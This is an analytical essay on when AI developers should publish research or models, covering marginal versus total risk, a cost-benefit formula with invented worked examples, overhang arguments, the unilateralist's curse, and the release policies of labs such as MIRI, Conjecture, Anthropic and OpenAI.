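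The rule can also weaken the safeguards on closed models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that in October 2025 the safety policies of at least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, let it adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

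Such a promise is hard to keep because a company can't see all of a competitor's safeguards and may underestimate them. Even if the company judges those safeguards correctly, the total risk can rise. Harm to users' mental health grows with the number of people using a poorly protected model, and attackers can combine two models with different strengths.

There is a good argument for judging an individual release by its marginal risk. If attackers already have an equally capable model that nobody can recall, withholding another one prevents little harm and loses all the benefits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a fixed historical baseline is consistent but could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues, who criticise comparisons with competitors, agree that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total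 risk. Defences may also improve, so more capable models won't necessarily cause more harm.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, disputes that one developer's contribution to risk is small. With only three to ten frontier developers, each might account for a tenth to a third of the total. That calculation treats the developers' shares as separate, but if attackers can switch to another model, removing one developer lowers the risk by less than its share. The post is more convincing on the general point that a rule is bad if it leads every developer to accept an unacceptable total.

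The objection therefore shows that a marginal estimate is incomplete, not that it is wrong. An assessor can deal with much of the problem by reporting two figures, one relative to the models available today and one relative to a fixed date before modern AI systems. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies are inconsistent about which of these baselines they use.

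With both figures, developers or a regulator could also limit the cumulative increase in risk. In the example above, a limit of 25% over the original risk would block the fifth release, which would bring the total increase to 28%. The fifth developer would be refused for an increase no larger than each of the first four had made, so the limit would require prior agreement on how to divide the allowed increase. It would also require every developer to report comparable results. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

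## Adding up the estimates and choosing a form of release

A developer can publish everything or nothing, but it can also wait, leave parts out or limit who gets access. To compare these options, an analyst can score each one against keeping the result private, which scores zero:

$$V = B - M - R - cS$$

$B$ is the benefit of the release, $M$ is the harm from the misuse it adds, and $R$ is the harm from rivals taking less care. $S$ is the date shift in weeks, and $c$ is the harm from advanced AI arriving a week earlier. $B$, $M$ and $R$ have to share a unit, which can be dollars or anything else the decision-makers can compare, such as the value of one good safety paper. $c$ is in that unit per week.

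People usually disagree about $c$ more than about any other term in the sum, so it's better to leave $c$ open and work out the values at which the ranking of the options changes. Two people who can't agree on a figure for $c$ may still agree that it is well above or below one of these values.

Extra investment is easy to count twice. Suppose a release leads a rival to spend another billion dollars. The money matters only if it brings advanced AI forward, which belongs in $S$, or if it comes with a rush that cuts testing, which belongs in $R$. To keep the two apart, the analyst can estimate $R$ by assuming that the arrival date stays the same and asking how much less careful rivals would be. The analyst can then estimate $c$ by assuming that developers are as careful as before and asking how much harm losing a week of preparation would do.

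In a hypothetical case, the extra spending brings advanced AI forward by one week, and the rival also drops four weeks of tests on its next model. The sum should include the one week at the rate $c$ and the lost tests in $R$. An analyst who set $c$ on the assumption that hurried developers test less would count those tests twice. Likewise, if $B$ includes medical discoveries made because AI arrived sooner, $c$ must exclude them.

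### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has a training method that it could publish now, publish in six months or keep private.

| | Publish now | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 10 | 8 |
| Added misuse | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harm from less care among rivals | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total before the date shift | 8 | 7 |
| Date shift | 2 weeks | 0.5 weeks |

Publishing now is worth $8 - 2c$ and waiting is worth $7 - 0.5c$. They are equal when

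$$c = \frac{8 - 7}{2 - 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

If the cost of a week, $c$, is below that threshold, the developer should publish now. Between the threshold and 14 units, waiting is better. Above 14 units, $7 - 0.5c$ is negative, and the developer should keep the method private.

A developer that considered only publishing now or never would switch from publishing to withholding at $c = 4$. For $c$ between 4 and 14, it would withhold a method that was worth publishing after a delay.

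The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Publishing now is best below | Withholding is best above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 14 |
| Publishing now shifts the date by 1 week | 2 | 14 |
| Publishing now shifts the date by 4 weeks | 0.29 | 14 |
| Waiting keeps benefits of only 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Publishing now does race harm of 3 | Never best | 14 |
| Waiting still shifts the date by 1 week | 1 | 7 |
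| Waiting shifts the date by nothing | 0.5 | Never best |

The lower threshold is fragile because it depends on the small difference between 8 and 7. A one-unit error in the estimated benefits of waiting could eliminate that difference, and few estimates of benefits are that precise. The upper threshold depends mostly on how much of the date shift remains after six months.

The example also favors waiting, because waiting keeps four-fifths of the benefits and removes three-quarters of the date shift. If another group would publish the method within those six months, the later release would cause almost no date shift, but it would also bring almost no benefit, because people would already have the method. An analyst can't assume quick rediscovery when estimating $S$ and slow rediscovery when estimating $B$. The example's numbers make sense only if much of the benefit comes from something rivals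 would not have supplied, such as careful documentation or a tool for safety researchers.

When $c$ is uncertain, the analyst can use its average, as long as $c$ and the size of the shift are unrelated. Someone who thinks it equally likely that AI arriving a week earlier does no harm or 4 units of harm would use 2. Publishing now is then worth 4 and waiting is worth 6. Someone who would welcome earlier AI can use a negative $c$. At $c = -1$, publishing now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 7.5.

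### Is earlier arrival a cost?

The case for more time is that safety researchers may need years to learn how to control very capable systems, and governments are slow to pass laws and hire people who understand the technology. A release that brings such systems forward by a week gives both groups a week less to prepare.

The case for speed is that people are waiting for the benefits. About 60 million people die each year, or 1.15 million a week. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths. Getting it a week earlier would save about 115,000 lives. If it also raised world output, now a little over $100 trillion a year, by a tenth, the extra week would add about $200 billion.

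Those 115,000 lives are about one in 70,000 of the world's population of just over 8 billion. If an extra week of preparation reduced the chance that AI kills everybody by more than one in 70,000, the week would save more lives than it lost. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, which is the main reason thoughtful people disagree even about the sign of $c$. Counting future generations, as Bostrom did, lowers the threshold much further.

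This comparison gives every week equal weight, but a week of preparation may be more valuable closer to the arrival of dangerous systems. A release that moves progress from one period to another could therefore do good or harm even if it hardly changes when those systems arrive.

### Progress that is stored up

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) extended his earlier argument about ChatGPT, that holding back leads to a more abrupt change later. If developers neglect an easy improvement, it stays available, and somebody will make it quickly once it becomes more profitable. People call this stored-up progress an *overhang*. Making the improvement now leaves less of an overhang for later.

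His example was language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and he worried about a world in which they spent only millions on agents. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day, slower progress later would offset half a day of that, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day once AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023.

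Let $g$ be the time given back for each day lost now, and $k$ the value of a later day compared with a day now. The cost of losing one day now is then

$$\text{net cost} = 1 - gk$$

in units of a day now. With his central guesses this is $1 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0$, so the speed-up does neither good nor harm.

| Time given back, $g$ | Later day worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
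|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |

Negative figures mean that the speed-up helps. The right-hand column is plausible on his view, because he thought one extra day in 2023 was far better for policy than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings.

This also changes the result of the worked example. Suppose its two weeks are lost soon after publication, each week lost now subtracts 2 units, and the same proportion of lost time comes back later under both options. If no time comes back, waiting is better by 6 to 4. With Christiano's central guesses, the shift causes no net loss, and publishing now is better by 8 to 7. If only a quarter of the time comes back, each lost week subtracts a net 1 unit, and waiting is better again, by 6.5 to 6.

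If $S$ measures when very powerful AI arrives, it is already net of the time regained, so the analyst should not subtract that time again. But the value placed on each week still needs adjusting, because the weeks lost and the weeks regained fall in different periods.

The figure of 0.5 does not apply to every release. Christiano pointed out in a footnote that speeding up everything by a day must bring the final date forward by exactly a day, so $g$ must average zero across all kinds of progress. He thought it was above zero for software and well below zero for better or more plentiful chips. The Chinchilla scaling laws were a software advance, so on this view slower progress later may have offset some of the time they saved. A paper on designing better chips could bring later progress forward by more than it brings forward progress now.

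He gave a reason why early spending might slow later growth in chip purchases as well as in software. If laboratories buy all the available chips this year, they can train bigger models next year, but the next increase has to wait for the chip-maker TSMC to produce more, and the one after that for new factories. This is plausible, but it's much less clear that the later slowdown would cancel as much as half the time gained.

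In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture replied that using up an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner, and that nobody knows in advance which capabilities are safe. It also pointed out that people can gain money and prestige by arguing for advancing capabilities, so they will find such arguments more easily and should hold them to a higher standard.

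Its main example was prompting models to use chain of thought. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about this for a few years before it became common knowledge, and the gap slowed progress drastically. Christiano disputed this history, writing that people had discovered it several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI had discussed it internally before training GPT-3. In his view, it didn't spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and it did not yet work very well. If he is right, silence about chain of thought delayed progress very little, because the technique needed better models to work well anyway.

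Little data supports the general claim. A researcher at AI Impacts replied to Christiano with preliminary, unpublished work on past technologies, in which large advances seemed not to affect the rate of later progress. That would put $g$ close to zero. The researcher warned that the dataset was small, the statistics were not rigorous, and most of the technologies followed steady exponential trends. Neither Christiano nor his critics had measured $g$ for AI.

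Another participant said that using up an overhang would clearly be good only if somebody would almost certainly use it up soon anyway and doing it early did not attract new money or ideas. These conditions are strict, and the release of ChatGPT, which showed what existing models could already do, did not meet the second.

In the same discussion, Christiano guessed that faster progress had switched from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and that in 2023 it was probably harmful but less so than people assumed. The mechanism also applies to slowdowns. A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that progress may partly catch up with its old trend once a temporary slowdown ends. Withholding a method for six months could then delay powerful AI by much less than six months.

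Christiano thought there was a clear case for sharing information about what models can and can't do, including test tasks, results and descriptions of a model's weaknesses. His "wild guess" was that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from accelerating AI progress. He argued that developers who work with the models every day already know most of this information, whereas outsiders, including policymakers, do not. The people pushing hardest for progress are also short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm does little to speed it up.

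An analyst should discount his guess somewhat, because he headed the parent organisation of ARC Evals, the team whose test results were at issue. The point about who learns most is still good, and an analyst can check it for any release by asking leading developers what they knew before. The point is weakest for surprising results, such as o1's first scores.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

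The sum so far assumes that one developer controls whether the information comes out, but often several could publish it. If each decides alone, publication depends on the most optimistic estimate among them, even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this the *unilateralist's curse*. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

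In their model, $N$ parties each estimate the value of an action. An estimate equals the true value $V^*$ plus a random error, and the errors are independent. If $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is below $x$, the probability that at least one party thinks the action worthwhile is

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

Suppose several laboratories have found the same training method, and publishing it would do 1 unit of harm, so $V^* = -1$. The errors in their estimates of $V^*$ follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each laboratory then has a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging publication to be good.

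| Laboratories that could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Adding more laboratories is enough to make a harmful release likely, even though none in this table is reckless or biased. Real laboratories read the same papers and hire from one another, so their errors are partly shared, which weakens the effect. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance would stay at 16% however many there were. Commercial motives make a harmful release more likely, because a company may count its own profit from a release as a benefit to everyone.

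Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, thought that nuclear secrecy stopped the public from scrutinising policy, so they pieced together the mechanism and printed it. They knew this might help other countries build the bomb but judged the benefit to be greater. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

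### Ways to correct for it

A laboratory can correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by publishing only when its estimate is well above zero. The threshold should rise with the number of parties. Bostrom and colleagues give a threshold of 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four, assuming errors of the size above and actions whose true values average zero with the same spread as the errors.

With four laboratories and a margin of 1, the chance that somebody publishes the harmful method falls from 50% to about 9%. The margin also makes good publications slightly less likely. If the true value were +1, the chance that at least one of the four publishes would fall from near certainty to 94%. For this to work, the laboratories have to know roughly how many others are in the same position and trust them to use a margin as well.

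Voting works better still. If five laboratories follow the majority, the harmful method is published 3% of the time instead of 58%, and a method with a true value of +1 is published 97% of the time. A laboratory that can't hold a vote can ask itself whether most of the others would approve. Existing institutions can also provide rules about who decides. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists stopped work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines.

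It isn't obvious who should vote. Limiting the vote to those able to publish excludes people who never did the research because they thought it was a bad idea, which biases the result towards release. It also excludes everyone else the release would affect. A party that intends to publish regardless of the outcome should arguably lose its vote.

Sharing evidence is the most natural remedy but the hardest to use for a secret finding, because telling the other laboratories about the method may be the release in dispute. An outside reviewer bound to secrecy avoids this problem by asking each laboratory for its estimate, or judging the case from scratch, without passing the method on.

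In 2023 a programme officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wanted to fund better measurements of language models' abilities, but expected the work to speed up AI somewhat. The officer asked 47 experienced people in AI safety whether it would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Even if all 17 who did not reply had been opposed, supporters would still have been a majority of the 47. But the officer had chosen the people, the replies were not anonymous, and many in the field depend on Open Philanthropy for money. One reader objected that an independent party should have run the survey, a change that any developer copying the method could easily make.

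Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic party decides. If any one of five laboratories can block a release whose true value is +1, and each does so when its own estimate is negative, the release goes ahead only 42% of the time. A review board whose members each hold a veto will therefore suppress many good papers, even if every member judges fairly.

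*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the whole approach. It cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support a rule of deferring to the group, since much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his peers with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right. They add that scholars used to be far too deferential, so the curse may once have helped offset that worse fault, but science now rewards people for being first.

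*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) offers a better way to decide when the curse matters. Many institutions already catch individual mistakes. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of trials will follow. Extra caution is needed where such checks are missing, which Armstrong thinks is true of small risks of disaster, badly regulated fields and new technologies. He placed future AI in all three groups, though not the AI of 2016. By this test, a developer can rely on its own judgement about a minor paper that others can correct, but should seek outside review before publishing the weights of a model that could help build a weapon.

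### How long the middle courses hold

| Form | What usually ends it | Evidence on how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the whole project quiet | A leak, or another group's announcement | DeepMind kept Gopher quiet for about a year after training it |
| Delaying weights | A comparable model from someone else | 4 to 7 months for GPT-2 |
| Publishing results without the method | Rivals' own research, now that they know it works | About two months from o1 to the first previews of rival reasoning models |
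| Structured access | Distillation, or a rival's open model | Open models trail closed ones by about four months on average |
| Early access for defenders or safety researchers | The wider release, or a leak | As long as the developer plans, if nobody leaks |

These cases measure different things, and several rivals had started work before the release. But they suggest that a restriction on a leading model usually lasts months rather than years.

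A planned delay will often end early. Suppose, with invented figures, that another group is equally likely to publish the method in any month, with an average wait of 6 months, and that a leak is equally likely in any month too, with an average wait of 24 months. The combined rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{24} \approx 0.21 \text{ per month}$$

The chance that the secret survives a six-month delay is $e^{-6\lambda}$, or about 29%. The average time gained is

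$$\frac{1 - e^{-6\lambda}}{\lambda} \approx 3.4 \text{ months}$$

A developer that extends the delay to a year gains only about one more month on average. Better security would also add little. Even if leaks were impossible, the six-month delay would gain the developer 3.8 months, because most of the loss comes from rediscovery.

The right form of release depends on which estimate is largest. If the main worry is misuse by people who could never train the model themselves, structured access keeps most of the benefits and lets the developer cut off abusers. It does much less to reduce a large date shift. Omitting the method helps if rivals lack only the method. If the result would surprise well-resourced rivals, the developer has to delay the announcement as well as the paper.

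Early access helps defenders only if they can use the time. A two-month head start may help a software company a lot, but it does very little for a hospital that needs a year to replace an old system. Safety researchers can use the time more easily, since they can begin experiments at once and publish when the model comes out. The developer should ask both defenders and safety researchers what they would do with a head start, and choose its length accordingly.

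Developers can combine these forms. They might give defenders a model first, then sell access to it, and publish the method once rivals have caught up. By then, publishing it would not make advances arrive sooner, but it would still help students, small companies and people checking the original claims.

### Written policies

Few organisations have published rules for deciding what to release. The strictest well-known policy comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that most of the institute's results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". They would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

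In its theoretical work, MIRI sought clearer concepts for thinking about how to direct powerful AI, but it could not tell in advance whether those concepts would also make AI more capable. It compared two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest possible error in a calculation without making computers faster, so sharing a finding like that would be safe. But probability theory turned out to be central to the discovery of machine learning. If its own findings might be like probability theory, MIRI wanted to wait, perhaps for a very long time, until it could see what they would lead to.

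Secrecy also changed how MIRI's staff worked. Researchers who expected to publish tended to avoid ideas that might prove dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Under the policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers before sharing it with the world. The sum leaves out this benefit, though the evidence for it is the researchers' own reports. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes and makes it hard for donors to judge the quality of the work. MIRI also thought that half-formed ideas would be of little use to others, in which case keeping them private does little good or harm.

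Conjecture adopted a more detailed system for handling information that would bring advanced AI closer. Staff mark every project as secret, private or public. Selected individuals may know about a secret project, selected groups may know about a private one, and staff may discuss public projects with anyone, using their discretion. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* also requires members of a secret project to agree to a written list of anything they may tell others.

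Before a private project becomes public, all its members must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. The outside vote is a good remedy for the unilateralist's curse. Requiring unanimity gives each member a veto, so the rule will also hold back some results that should be published. A reader of the policy complained that deciding by consensus would slow a company down. That matters less for a company whose main fear is releasing too much, since it can still publish a paper it wrongly withheld but can't recall one it has published.

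Anthropic has described a looser approach. It weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of acceleration in each case, treats no field of research as automatically safe to publish, and sends difficult cases to formal review. In 2023 it said it rarely published work on capabilities.

In 2021, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, recommended that researchers discuss possible harms in their papers, that research leaders consider those harms early in a project, and that conferences set up a separate review for risky papers. Considering harms early is the most useful of these, because a team that has spent a year on a paper has strong reasons to publish it.

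Competition can lead a company to restrict publication in the same ways that caution would. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months, and that its researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. When a company weighs publication for itself, it also counts the profit it would lose if rivals learned its methods, which the sum above leaves out. A delay chosen for profit could be the right length for everyone else only by coincidence. The company has the same commercial reason to hold back a safety technique that would help its rivals, even though sharing it could do a great deal of good.

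### Restricted releases in 2026

Developers have since restricted whole models because of what the models can do. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos in 2026. On 1 September OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Two days later OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

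This arrangement splits one model into two releases. Most customers get the general benefits, a few testers get the dangerous capability, and rivals learn from the announcement that the capability exists.

Astra was released only five weeks ago, so it is too early to tell how long the restriction will keep similar abilities out of general use. The best guide is the UK AI Security Institute's estimate in July that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If the same lag applies to Astra, a comparable model that anyone can download will appear between January and April 2027. Defenders would have until then to find the flaws such a model could exploit and get the fixes installed.
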